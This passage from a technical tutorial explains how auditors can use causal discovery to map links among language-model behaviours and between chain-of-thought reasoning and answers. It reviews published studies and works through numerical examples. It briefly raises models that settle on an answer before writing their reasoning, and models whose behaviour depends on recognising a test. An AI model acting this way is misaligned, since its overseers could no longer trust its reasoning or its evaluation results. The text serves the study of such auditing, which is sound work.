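W = U₁

A = 0.8W + U₂

H = 0.4W − 0.5A + U₃

Warmth now raises hedging by 0.4 directly and lowers it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through agreement, so the total effect is 0.

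| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| W and A | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| A and H | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| W and H | 0 | 0.30 |

The PC algorithm removes the line between W and H because they are uncorrelated. It does this without conditioning on A, so it treats A as a collider and returns W → A ← H. This graph omits the arrow from warmth to hedging and reverses the one from agreement to hedging. An auditor who relied on it would expect a change in agreement to have no effect on hedging, but each extra unit of agreement lowers hedging by 0.5.

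Collecting more replies does not help. If the noise is normally distributed, the following system has the same joint distribution, and W → A ← H is its correct graph:

W = noise of variance 1

H = noise of variance 1.25

A = 0.8W − 0.4H + noise of variance 0.8

Setting warmth alone does not reveal the missing arrow either. Substituting the equation for A into the equation for H gives

H = 0.4W − 0.5(0.8W + U₂) + U₃ = −0.5U₂ + U₃,

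which does not contain W. But if the auditor holds agreement at a value a, the equation becomes H = 0.4W − 0.5a + U₃, and each extra unit of warmth raises hedging by 0.4. With about 100 replies at each of two warmth levels one unit apart, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence if effect strengths were random. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) argues that it is common in systems that evolved or were designed to be stable. In the paper's example, gene A affects gene C directly, but gene B compensates, so suppressing A leaves C unchanged. A developer could create a similar pattern by training a model to hedge by the same amount whatever its tone.

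### Finding arrows without independence tests

Mazaheri and colleagues replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption, which they call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. It relies on a variable's most immediate children, which are the variables it affects directly and by no other path. In the cancellation example, agreement is a most immediate child of warmth, but hedging is not, because warmth also affects it through agreement. Once the auditor fixes agreement, which closes that second path, hedging becomes a most immediate child too.

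The assumption is that an intervention on a variable always changes its most immediate children, whichever other variables the auditor holds fixed. Only one path leads from the variable to each of these children, so no other effect can cancel the change. In a linear system, the assumption therefore holds as long as every arrow has a nonzero coefficient.

With limited data, the coefficients also have to be large enough to detect. If 25 coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, there is a 22% chance that at least one is smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. Mazaheri and colleagues show that the corresponding version of ordinary faithfulness fails whenever a coefficient is that small, and also in other cases where large effects cancel.

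Their algorithm for hard interventions has two steps:

1. Set each variable alone and draw an arrow to every other variable that changes. Then add an arrow from each variable to everything downstream of it.
2. Take the variables in causal order. For each arrow into a variable, hold that variable's other remaining candidate causes fixed and intervene on the variable at the start of the arrow. If the variable at its end does not change, delete the arrow.

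In the cancellation example, setting warmth changes agreement, and setting agreement changes hedging. Step 1 therefore places hedging downstream of warmth and adds the arrow W → H, even though setting warmth alone does not change hedging. In step 2, the auditor fixes agreement and varies warmth. Hedging changes, so the algorithm keeps the arrow. In the original chain, the same test leaves hedging unchanged, so the algorithm correctly deletes the arrow.

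For ten behaviours, the algorithm needs ten single interventions and at most 45 further comparisons, while leave-one-out discovery needs up to 23,040. The algorithm needs fewer partly because it rules out cycles and partly because it tests each arrow against only one setting of the other variables. Testing only one setting can miss real arrows when effects depend on context. Suppose warmth affects hedging only in replies that disagree with the user, and the auditor's intervention on agreement always makes replies agree. The algorithm would delete the arrow from warmth to hedging, which leave-one-out discovery would find. Mazaheri and colleagues' assumption excludes such cases.

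### When only k variables can be set at once

Step 2 may require the auditor to set nine of ten behaviours at the same time. Mazaheri and colleagues therefore give a second version of the algorithm for auditors who can set at most k variables at once. To test an arrow, this version finds the smallest set of variables that blocks every other path between the arrow's two ends. It runs the test only if that set has fewer than k members, because the auditor also has to set the variable at the start of the arrow.

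With k = 1, the algorithm cannot test any arrows and returns the transitive closure. With k = 2, it can distinguish W → A → H from the same graph with an extra arrow W → H. But if warmth affects hedging only through agreement and, separately, through length, the auditor has to fix both while varying warmth to rule out a direct arrow, which requires k = 3. With k = 2, the algorithm would keep a false arrow from warmth to hedging.

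In general, the algorithm recovers the whole graph if k is greater than the number of variables needed to block all paths between any two variables with no direct arrow between them. Otherwise, some false arrows may remain, though the algorithm never deletes a true one. Independence tests on recorded replies can then remove some of the false arrows.

If all effects are linear, an auditor who can set only one behaviour at a time can use the sizes of the effects as well as the change sets. In the running example, where the causal order is W, A, H, the direct effect of warmth on hedging is

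(total effect of W on H) − (total effect of W on A) × (total effect of A on H).

This gives −0.4 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0 for the original chain and 0 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.4 for the cancellation example. The calculation also works with soft interventions that shift only their targets, but it can fail if the effects are not linear.

Mazaheri and colleagues' algorithm needs hard interventions, because an intervention that only weakens a variable's link to its causes leaves some paths open. Suppose an auditor tries to fix agreement in the original chain but only reduces the effect of warmth on it from 0.8 to 0.2. An extra unit of warmth still lowers hedging by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With about 2,000 replies per condition, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting this change and therefore wrongly keeping the arrow from warmth to hedging.

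### Results on simulated graphs

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 random linear systems, each with 10 variables and about 25 arrows. They drew 1,000 observational samples and 1,000 samples for each intervention. Each intervention cut a variable off from its causes and shifted it by a chosen number of noise standard deviations. They measured error by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrow additions, deletions or reversals needed to correct the graph.

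They compared the algorithm with two methods that use independence tests. One runs PC on the observational data and then uses the interventions to direct the lines. The other, IGSP, searches over causal orders using both kinds of data. With coefficients between −1 and 1, the results depended on the strength of the interventions:

- With shifts of one standard deviation, all the methods had similar errors.
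- With shifts of two, the new algorithm did better than both of the others once it could set three variables at a time.
- With shifts of five or more, it needed to set only two at a time to do better.
- With shifts of ten and no limit on the number of variables set, its SHD was about 4.

The new algorithm had an advantage in this comparison because it could request further experiments on several variables at once. The other two methods received only the observational data and the single-variable interventions.

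In a second test, the coefficients lay between −0.1 and 0.1. The methods that use independence tests had an SHD of about 15 to 19 at every intervention strength, while the new algorithm's was about 6 with shifts of five standard deviations. The difference is more likely due to weak effects than to cancelling paths, which is the explanation Mazaheri and colleagues give. With coefficients this small, a path of two arrows has an effect of at most 0.01, so it can cancel only a very weak direct effect. A coefficient of 0.05 is hard to detect in 1,000 observational samples, but shifting the cause by five standard deviations changes the affected variable by 0.25, which is much easier to detect.

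Auditors of language models may be unable to intervene this strongly. If agreement is scored from 1 to 5 and its noise has a standard deviation of one point, the largest possible shift is only four standard deviations. When Mazaheri and colleagues varied the strength of the effects and the interventions, PC followed by interventions did best when both were weakest.

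## When the recovered graph is not unique

Several of the methods above end with more than one graph. PC leaves three for the running example, and single interventions on ten behaviours in a line leave billions. This matters only when the remaining graphs imply different answers to the auditor's question, which they may do for some questions and not others.

### What a claim of identifiability has to include

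A claim of identifiability is incomplete unless it names the quantity sought, the interventions the auditor may make, and the set of graphs that still fit the results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who study the internals of language models to state their findings in this form. They count a quantity as identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has one value throughout each class and different values in different classes. They write about activations, but the definition also works for behaviour scores.

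The table applies it to the running example, where the true graph is W → A → H. Its entries assume unlimited data, faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

| Quantity sought | Interventions | Graphs left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an arrow between W and H? | None | W → A → H, W ← A → H, W ← A ← H | No, in all three |
| How much does H change when W rises by 1? | None | The same three | −0.4, 0 or 0 |
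| How much does H change when W rises by 1? | Set W | W → A → H | −0.4 |
| Does W affect H directly? | Set each behaviour alone and record only the change sets | W → A → H, with or without W → H | Undecided |

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how far published wording goes beyond the evidence. They compared 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them, using Pearl's three levels of causal question (association, intervention and counterfactual). Readers could take about half of the claims to be stronger than the methods support. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Assigning a level to a verb such as "encodes" requires judgement.

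Three kinds of claim about a model's behaviours are easy to confuse. "Warm replies agree more" describes an association, and "making replies warmer raises agreement" describes the result of an intervention. "This reply would have disagreed if it had been colder" is a counterfactual about a single reply, which an auditor can't test through most interfaces.

### Two systems that prompts cannot separate

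For some pairs of behaviours, the graphs left over make opposite predictions, and no choice of prompts can decide between them. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user, and let B be 1 if it praises the user. Consider two invented systems:

- In the persona system, the prompt sets a hidden persona U to 1 with probability q. A always equals U, and B matches U 90% of the time. There is no arrow between A and B.
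- In the direct system, the prompt sets A to 1 with probability q, and B matches A 90% of the time. The graph is A → B.

In the persona system, A and U are always equal, so B matches A exactly when it matches U. Both systems therefore give the same joint distribution:

P(A = 1, B = 1) = 0.9q

P(A = 1, B = 0) = 0.1q

P(A = 0, B = 1) = 0.1(1 − q)

P(A = 0, B = 0) = 0.9(1 − q)

Adding the two cases with B = 1 gives P(B = 1) = 0.1 + 0.8q. Praise appears in 26% of replies when q = 0.2 and in 74% when q = 0.8, whichever system produced them.

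More prompts do not help, because each prompt only selects a value of q, and the systems match at every value. Any discovery algorithm therefore receives data with the same distribution from both systems and draws an arrow from A to B with the same probability for both, so it must be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

Varying the prompt rules out some alternatives. If the prompt acted only on praise, and praise caused agreement, the share of praising replies that also agree would be the same for every prompt. Here it rises from 69% at q = 0.2 to 97% at q = 0.8. But systems between the original two also produce the same data. Suppose B follows U in a fraction s of replies and A in the rest, matching whichever it follows 90% of the time. The effect of A on B is then 0.8(1 − s), which can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

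The auditor can distinguish the two systems only by setting A independently of the persona. In the direct system, P(B = 1) becomes 0.9 when A is set to 1 and 0.1 when A is set to 0. In the persona system, it stays at 0.1 + 0.8q either way. Recorded replies cannot replace this experiment, because the persona system never produces an agreeing reply with U = 0 on its own. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that, for concepts inside a model, nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without seeing one change while the other stays the same.

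### When fixing part of a reply is enough

An auditor can set A by writing the reply's opening words, if the interface allows this and the reply expresses agreement there. Something earlier, such as the system prompt, must already have settled the persona, and the auditor should choose the opening at random. If q = 0.5, the persona system praises the user in half of the continuations after either opening. The direct system praises the user in 90% of continuations after an agreeing opening and 10% after a disagreeing one. Twenty replies with each opening would usually be enough to distinguish the two systems.

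If the agreement comes later in the reply, the auditor can keep the model's text up to the sentence that agrees, replace that sentence and let the model continue. This does not work for a property that runs through the whole reply, such as warmth, or for praise that comes before the agreement.

The words the auditor writes in the model's reply may change the persona. If the reply starts with "You're right", the model may continue as a character who would write that. Praise would then rise even if the prompt had set the persona to 0. The auditor could correctly conclude that agreement in the opening leads to praise in the rest of the reply, but not that it would do so if the persona stayed fixed.

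### When noise in A helps

The persona system is hard to detect partly because A copies U perfectly. Suppose instead that A, like B, matches U only 90% of the time, with independent errors. The auditor can then check whether the prompt still makes a difference to praise among agreeing replies.

| Share of agreeing replies that praise the user | q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona system with noisy A | 65% | 88% |
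| Direct system | 90% | 90% |

In the direct system, the prompt affects praise only through agreement, so its influence disappears once agreement is fixed. In the persona system, A is an imperfect sign of U, and the prompt still carries information about U.

This test fails if the prompt can affect praise (B) directly. A third system, with no persona, can then reproduce the noisy data exactly. In this system, the prompt affects both behaviours, and agreement also affects praise. The system agrees (A = 1) with probability 0.26 under the first prompt and 0.74 under the second. When it agrees, it praises the user with probability 0.65 under the first prompt and 0.88 under the second. When it disagrees, those probabilities are 0.12 and 0.35.

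Such a system always exists, because any joint distribution satisfies

P(A, B | prompt) = P(A | prompt) × P(B | A, prompt).

Swapping the roles of agreement and praise gives another system that fits the data equally well, with an arrow from praise to agreement. So if a prompt may act on both behaviours directly, data from prompts alone can never show that there is an arrow between them or which way it points.

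### Feedback across turns

In a conversation, a warm reply may lead the user to write something that the model then agrees with, and agreement may lead the user to write something that the model answers warmly. If the auditor scores warmth and agreement over whole conversations, each can affect the other:

W = cA + U₁

A = bW + U₂

The recorded variances and covariance of W and A give three numbers, but the system has four unknowns: b, c and the two noise variances. In the running example, W has variance 1, A has variance 1.64 and their covariance is 0.8. These values fit b = 0.8 with c = 0, b = 0 with c = 0.49, and a continuous range of pairs in between, such as b = 0.49 with c = 0.25.

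Hard interventions identify both coefficients: setting warmth reveals b, and setting agreement reveals c.

It is often easier to break the loop by writing all the user's messages in advance. The auditor can then score each turn separately, which gives a graph without cycles because later replies cannot affect earlier ones. With suitable interventions, the auditor can still identify how the model responds to earlier turns, but not the long-run levels of warmth and agreement with real users, which also depend on how those users react.

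### Near-deterministic relations

Suppose a model apologises in 99% of its refusals and 1% of its other replies, and the auditor wants to know whether refusing or apologising leads it to suggest an alternative. To detect a 10-point effect of apologising among refusals, the auditor needs about 200 refusals without an apology. Only 1% of refusals lack an apology, so the auditor must collect about 20,000 refusals.

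If the model apologises whenever it refuses and at no other time, the auditor cannot tell from recorded replies whether the suggestion depends on refusal, apology or both. Once the auditor fixes refusal, apology does not vary, so it is trivially independent of the suggestion, and the same is true with the roles reversed. PC can therefore remove both lines to the suggestion, even though the suggestion depends on at least one of the two. The auditor can still identify their combined effect, for example by making the model refuse and apologise together. To divide that effect between them, the auditor has to produce one without the other, perhaps with an opening that refuses without apologising.

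Sampling settings can create the same difficulty. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so the prompt fully determines every behaviour. Interventions can also create it if they hold a variable almost constant. In their simulations, Mazaheri and colleagues gave each variable they intervened on a standard deviation of 0.5, because a smaller spread close to zero would have made the partial correlations that IGSP uses unstable.

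### Graphs that differ between contexts

Pooling replies from different contexts can make behaviours look connected when they are independent within each context. Suppose half of an auditor's prompts are casual and half are technical. Of the replies to casual prompts, 80% are warm and 80% agree with the user. For technical prompts, both figures are 20%. Warmth and agreement are independent within each group, but in the pooled data their correlation is 0.36, and 34% of replies show both, compared with the 25% expected if they were independent. The type of prompt is a common cause here, much as a shared base model can be when researchers compare capabilities across models. Analysing the two groups separately removes the false connection.

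The arrows may also differ between contexts. Warmth might affect agreement in casual conversations, while agreement affects warmth in technical ones. No single DAG then describes the model. If the auditor can label the contexts, each context's graph is identifiable under the usual conditions. Some contexts are hard to label, such as whether the model has recognised a test. Experiments on an unlabelled mix of contexts identify only average effects, which can change when the mix does. In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues report that a common gap between claim and evidence arises when researchers generalise findings beyond the one distribution of inputs they tested.

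An arrow can go completely undetected when the effect it represents depends on another behaviour. Suppose warmth and formality each appear in half of replies, independently, and the model hedges when exactly one of them is present. Any two of the three behaviours are independent, so the PC algorithm returns a graph with no edges. Making every reply warm does not reveal the effect either, since the model still hedges in half of its replies.

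This system violates even Mazaheri and colleagues' weaker version of faithfulness, because warmth affects hedging only directly, yet setting warmth alone does not change hedging. Leave-one-out discovery finds the arrow from warmth to hedging because it varies warmth while holding formality fixed.

### Near-violations of faithfulness

With limited data, near-cancellation is a greater danger than exact cancellation, and much more common. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that exact cancellation has probability zero if a system's coefficients come from any continuous distribution.

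Suppose the direct effect of warmth on hedging is 0.35 instead of the 0.4 in the earlier cancellation example. The total effect is then −0.05, and the correlation between warmth and hedging is −0.04. With 1,000 replies, a test at the 5% level fails to detect this correlation about 71% of the time. PC would then usually return W → A ← H, the same wrong graph as when the effects cancel exactly. The auditor needs about 3,900 replies for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

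In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how common near-violations of faithfulness are. They generated random linear systems with normal noise and coefficients between −1 and 1, then counted those where at least one dependence implied by the graph had a partial correlation smaller than a threshold λ. For ten variables with two connections each on average, the share was nearly 100% at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.001 takes about 7.8 million replies.

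Many of the small partial correlations must come from long paths, whose effects are products of several coefficients, or from paths that nearly cancel. Weak arrows alone are too rare to explain these figures, because a graph of this kind has about ten arrows and only about a 10% chance that at least one coefficient is below 0.01.

The shape of the graph matters a great deal. Uhler and colleagues also derived minimum shares for particular shapes, and their formulas give these values for ten variables:

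| Shape | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single ring of connections, without a directed cycle | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One variable affecting another through eight separate intermediates | Over 99% | Over 99% | 64% |

Larger coefficients reduced the problem considerably for trees but hardly at all for graphs with many parallel paths, whose effects can cancel in more ways. These shares depend on the assumption that coefficients are uniformly distributed, and a near-violation does not necessarily make the whole graph wrong. PC does not use every partial correlation, but when Uhler and colleagues counted only those needed to find the connections, the shares for random graphs fell only slightly.

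A known causal order removes most of the difficulty. Uhler and colleagues point out that with three variables in a known order, the analyst only needs to test whether each coefficient is zero. In the near-cancellation example, an auditor who knows the order is W, A, H can test for the arrow from warmth to hedging with agreement held fixed. The partial correlation is 0.26, and about 110 replies give an 80% chance of detecting it. Arrows with very small coefficients still go undetected, but missing one no longer reverses the direction of other arrows.

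If the order is unknown, an auditor can use a procedure that can leave some questions open. Uhler and colleagues mention one that gives up some identifiability to rely on a weaker assumption, called k-triangle-faithfulness, and reports some cases as "undecidable".

### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a much stronger result, but for a causal graph of an agent's environment rather than a graph among its behaviours. They show that an observer can recover this graph from the agent's decisions alone.

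The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision to maximise a utility, meaning a numerical score. It assumes that:

- the observer knows the utility function and the environment variables that might matter, which include all common causes;
- the decision does not change any environment variable that affects the utility;
- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves;
- the agent chooses optimally under every local intervention on the environment, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

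A local intervention changes a variable using a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing or flipping its value. It can also hide an observation from the agent. For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, the agent's choices uniquely identify the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, an agent decides whether to treat a patient without seeing whether the patient has been exposed to a disease (X) or infected (Y). Treating an infected patient scores 1, treating an uninfected one scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The observer wants to know p, the probability of infection when X is set to 1.

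1. The observer sets X to 1. If p = 0.8, treatment scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the agent treats.
2. The observer sets X to 1 and Y to 0. Treatment would score −1, so the agent does not treat.
3. The observer applies the intervention from step 1 with probability m and the one from step 2 otherwise, and tells the agent the value of m but not which intervention occurred. Treatment scores m(2p − 1) − (1 − m) = 2pm − 1 on average, so the agent starts to treat when m passes 1/(2p).
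4. The observer varies m and finds that the agent switches at 0.625. Solving 1/(2p) = 0.625 gives p = 0.8.

Repeating the procedure with X set to 0 gives the probability of infection without exposure. If the two probabilities differ, exposure affects infection. In larger environments, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the utility directly and work back towards their causes. They find each variable's direct causes using interventions that fix the other variables.

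The qualification "almost all" excludes cases such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average, since an agent that maximises the average need not respond to it.

The result still holds approximately if the agent is only nearly optimal. If the agent in the example can score up to 0.05 below the best possible average, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.594 and m = 0.656, so the observer learns only that p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that for small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph.

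Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with the persona example because their observer can intervene on each variable in the graph and uses the agent's decision only as a measurement. An auditor studying warmth, agreement and praise wants a graph of those outputs, but often cannot set them separately. A language model also has no known utility function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, because many pairs of goal and model produce the same behaviour. Levine adds that the theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the recovered model internally.

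Later work relaxes some of the conditions but still recovers the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract a predictive model of the environment from an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on its behaviour in an environment where nobody has yet seen it act. These bounds are the theoretical limit of prediction from behavioural data alone.

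All of Richens and Everitt's guarantees assume that the observer can make unlimited queries and that each query returns the agent's exact probability of choosing each action. A real query returns one sampled action. If the agent always makes the best choice, a sampled action is nearly as informative. If the observer in the example draws 1,000 random values of m and records how often the agent declines to treat, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 0.02. But a nearly optimal agent may choose at random, and one action then reveals little about its choice probabilities.

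In September 2026, Levine listed the finite version as an open problem. The problem is to find how many experiments are needed to determine the graph, and the conditional probabilities to within a chosen error, when the variables are binary, the utility is known and each query returns a single action. Another part of the problem is to find how that number depends on how far the agent falls short of the best score. Levine suggests starting with two-variable environments, where we can compute exactly which models fit the observed behaviour.

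## Causal graphs reported for language models

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about recovering a graph of an agent's surroundings. Researchers have also published causal graphs of language models themselves, but the nodes are seldom behaviour variables such as warmth or hedging. The table shows what the nodes are in three kinds of these graphs.

| Graph | Nodes | What varies | One data point |
|---|---|---|---|
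| Concepts | Up to five concepts that the model sees in a text, and its classification of the text | The text, which the model rewrites | One text |
| Reasoning | Instruction, written reasoning and answer | The instruction or the reasoning, which researchers edit | One problem |
| Capabilities | Three abilities inferred from benchmark scores | The fine-tuning, which other developers chose | One fine-tuned model |

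### Concepts that a model sees in a text

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues graph how a model sorts texts into classes, for example how it decides whether a patient's description suggests migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Their method has four phases:

1. The model classifies every text. Its answers replace the correct ones from then on, because the aim is to explain what the model does, right or wrong.
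2. The model looks at small batches of texts with its own classifications and proposes concepts that tell the classes apart, such as fever. It then labels each text with the classes that each concept supports there.
3. The model rewrites the texts to produce more varied data.
4. An algorithm infers a causal graph from the concept labels and classifications.

A concept can support any subset of the three diseases, so it has 2³ = 8 possible values. Five such concepts have 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, but the original dataset has only 1,448 descriptions, so most combinations never occur in it. Phase 3 is meant to fill these gaps.

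Each original text starts a chain of 11 rounds. In each round, the method goes through the concepts one at a time and picks a class at random for each. The model then rewrites the text so that the concept supports that class, or removes the support if it is already there. In the paper's toy example of classifying papayas as tasty or not, a rewrite changes a "mushy" papaya to a "firm" one and keeps its colour the same.

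The model then labels the new text. The method accepts the rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed, depending on the setting. After a rejection, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next edit.

The algorithm in phase 4 is σ-CG, which Forré and Mooij published in 2018. Like PC, it works from conditional independences, but it allows feedback loops and hidden common causes. It replaces d-separation with σ-separation. Under this rule, conditioning on a non-collider blocks a path only if that variable has an arrow along the path to a variable outside its own loop. No set of variables can therefore separate two members of the same loop, so independence tests cannot show which members affect each other directly.

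Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also require that nothing in the graph affects the text, that the classification affects nothing, and that the text affects the classification only through the listed concepts.

### Results on three models and three tasks

The team studied Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Besides making diagnoses, the models classified 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative and chose the better of two replies to questions from Reddit. For the Reddit task, the team drew a separate graph for each question, 76 in all, because the reasons for preferring a reply depend on the topic.

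On the diagnosis task, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two of them added fatigue. These match the variables underlying the synthetic patient descriptions, but the arrows differed between models. For film reviews, the concepts also differed. All three models proposed enjoyment, but only Gemini proposed sincerity.

Nobody knows the true graphs, so the team tested how well each node's direct causes predict it. They compared these predictions with those from other sets of concepts, each missing at least one direct cause. The direct causes beat the average alternative in all 18 comparisons, by 1 to 11 percentage points. On the diagnosis task, for example, they correctly predicted 67% of GPT-OSS's classifications, compared with 59% for the average alternative and 33% for guessing.

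This test is lenient because many of the alternative sets contain fewer concepts, and so less information. Good prediction also cannot confirm the direction of an arrow between two concepts, because an effect helps predict its cause.

To check stability, the team compared the graphs learned at successive stages of phase 3 on the diagnosis and review tasks. The number of arrows that differed between stages eventually fell to zero for Gemini and Qwen, and settled at a low but nonzero level for GPT-OSS. Each stage includes the data from all earlier stages, so the graphs would tend to settle anyway.

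### When the model under study makes the data

The concept graphs depend most on the assumption that a model's concept labels reflect judgements it also makes when it classifies. The model labels concepts and classifies texts in response to separate prompts, so a label cannot itself influence a classification. An arrow from fever to the diagnosis makes sense only if the fever label reflects something that also happens inside the model during diagnosis.

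The labels could instead reflect the diagnosis. Suppose the model infers migraine from the text as a whole and then marks every symptom as supporting migraine. That inference would determine the labels, but the graph would still show arrows from symptoms to diagnosis, because the constraints forbid arrows in the other direction.

Arrows between concepts have a similar problem. If the model removes a fever from a description and the label for fatigue changes, the rewrite may also have deleted a mention of tiredness, or the model may interpret the same mention differently without the fever. An arrow from fever to fatigue could therefore reflect how the model rewrites descriptions rather than how it interprets them.

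The limit on drift also distorts the data. In an invented example, fever affects three other concepts, and a clean edit to fever changes each of them 80% of the time, independently. If the limit allows only one other concept to change, it rejects about 90% of these edits. Among the accepted edits, each of the three concepts changes only 31% of the time, and no two ever change together. The limit removes most of the evidence for fever's effects and makes the three concepts appear to suppress one another.

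The algorithm does not treat the rewrites as experiments either, because it receives the labels and classifications but no record of which concept each edit targeted. One original text can also have up to 55 rewrites that differ only slightly, so independence tests that treat these as separate data points will overstate the evidence.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's own labels and edits may cause errors in the graph, and they suggest human audits or checks by several models. Outside labellers could check whether a rewrite changed only what it should have, but their labels could not replace the model's own, because the graph would then no longer describe what the model perceives.

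The assumption that every influence on the model's choice passes through the listed concepts is also doubtful. On the Reddit task, swapping the order of the two replies changed the model's choice in over 30% of cases. The team showed each pair in both orders to balance this out, but a graph whose only causes are concepts such as clarity and depth cannot represent the effect of order.

### Instruction, reasoning and answer

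Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Its graph has three nodes: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. The instruction is the wording around the question, and the question itself stays fixed.

They intervened by editing text. To corrupt the reasoning, they replaced the numbers in mathematical steps with random digits, or negated the last third of the statements in logic problems. For some tasks, they also substituted a correct worked solution. To change the instruction, they had GPT-4 rephrase it for a role such as a chef or a detective, or added a hint that a wrong answer was correct.

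There is no search algorithm. An arrow into the answer is present if an edit changes accuracy significantly (p < 0.01 in McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that go from right to wrong with the number that go from wrong to right). Two yes-or-no results give four types of graph:

| | Editing the reasoning changes accuracy | Editing the reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing the instruction changes accuracy** | Full connection | Common cause |
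| **Editing the instruction does not** | Causal chain | Isolation |

In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In the common-cause type, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning only explains an answer the model reached in some other way. In the isolation type, the answer depends on neither the instruction nor the reasoning and may come straight from the question.

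The results for GPT-3.5 include three of the types. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No edit | Corrupted reasoning | Correct solution supplied | Misleading hint | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 74.2 | 1.8 | 100 | 74.6 | Causal chain |
| Addition | 78.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 22.8 | Common cause |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.0 | 42.7 | 77.7 | 50.3 | Full connection |
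| FOLIO (logic) | 58.8 | 49.5 | – | 56.3 | Causal chain |

Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and found 4 causal chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 cases of isolation. GPT-4's results on addition show how little written reasoning can affect the answer, since its steps were wrong but its answer was right in 74% of the problems.

### What the order of writing rules out

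Because a language model writes from left to right, the answer cannot affect the reasoning before it, and neither can affect the instruction. This order reduces the number of possible DAGs over the three variables from 25 to 8. Bao and colleagues assume the arrow from instruction to reasoning and test only the two arrows into the answer, which leaves the 4 types above.

Even when the reasoning comes before the answer, a model may choose the answer internally before it starts to reason, and then write steps that lead there. That choice would be a hidden common cause of the reasoning and the answer. As in the earlier persona example, we cannot tell from recorded replies whether the reasoning affects the answer, but we can find out by replacing the reasoning.

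### Reasoning models

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the tests to reasoning models, which produce long "thinking" before the visible steps. They added the thinking as a fourth node and corrupted it in a separate experiment while holding the visible steps fixed.

Corrupting the thinking of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 barely changed its accuracy on multiplication. Accuracy was 99.0% without edits, 98.8% with corrupted thinking, 98.2% with a misleading hint and 65.2% with corrupted steps. Only the last change was significant. This experiment measures only the direct effect of the thinking. The total effect could be much larger, since the thinking may determine what the steps contain.

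Fu and colleagues classified five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each. Causal chains made up 30% of the cases for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. Training seemed to matter more than whether a model used thinking. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output had causal chains on half of the tasks, as did an ordinary model with the same starting point as one of them. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each had causal chains on five of the six tasks. Both were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward.

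The team applied this kind of training to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The number of causal chains rose from 1 of 6 to 4 of 6, but the effect sizes changed much less. Corrupting the steps removed 61.2% of the model's accuracy on average before training and 58.7% after it. Misleading hints removed 7.5% before and 5.5% after, but on addition their effect grew from 7.2% to 20.4%. One of the new causal chains appeared when the effect of the hint on a logic task fell from a significant 3.1% to a non-significant 1.9%.

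### How far the types depend on the test

If every non-significant effect counts as a missing arrow, the type depends on the number of questions tested. In the GPT-3.5 results, the misleading hint lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which was significant with 600 questions, while a larger drop of 2.5 points on FOLIO was not significant with 204 questions.

Fu and colleagues tested a version of Mistral-7B that rarely got multiplication problems right. Each kind of edit removed 60% of its accuracy, but the model had so few correct answers to lose that neither effect was significant. The case therefore counts as isolation.

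McNemar's test can also miss effects that cancel. If an edit turned 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the test would show no effect, although at least 100 answers had changed.

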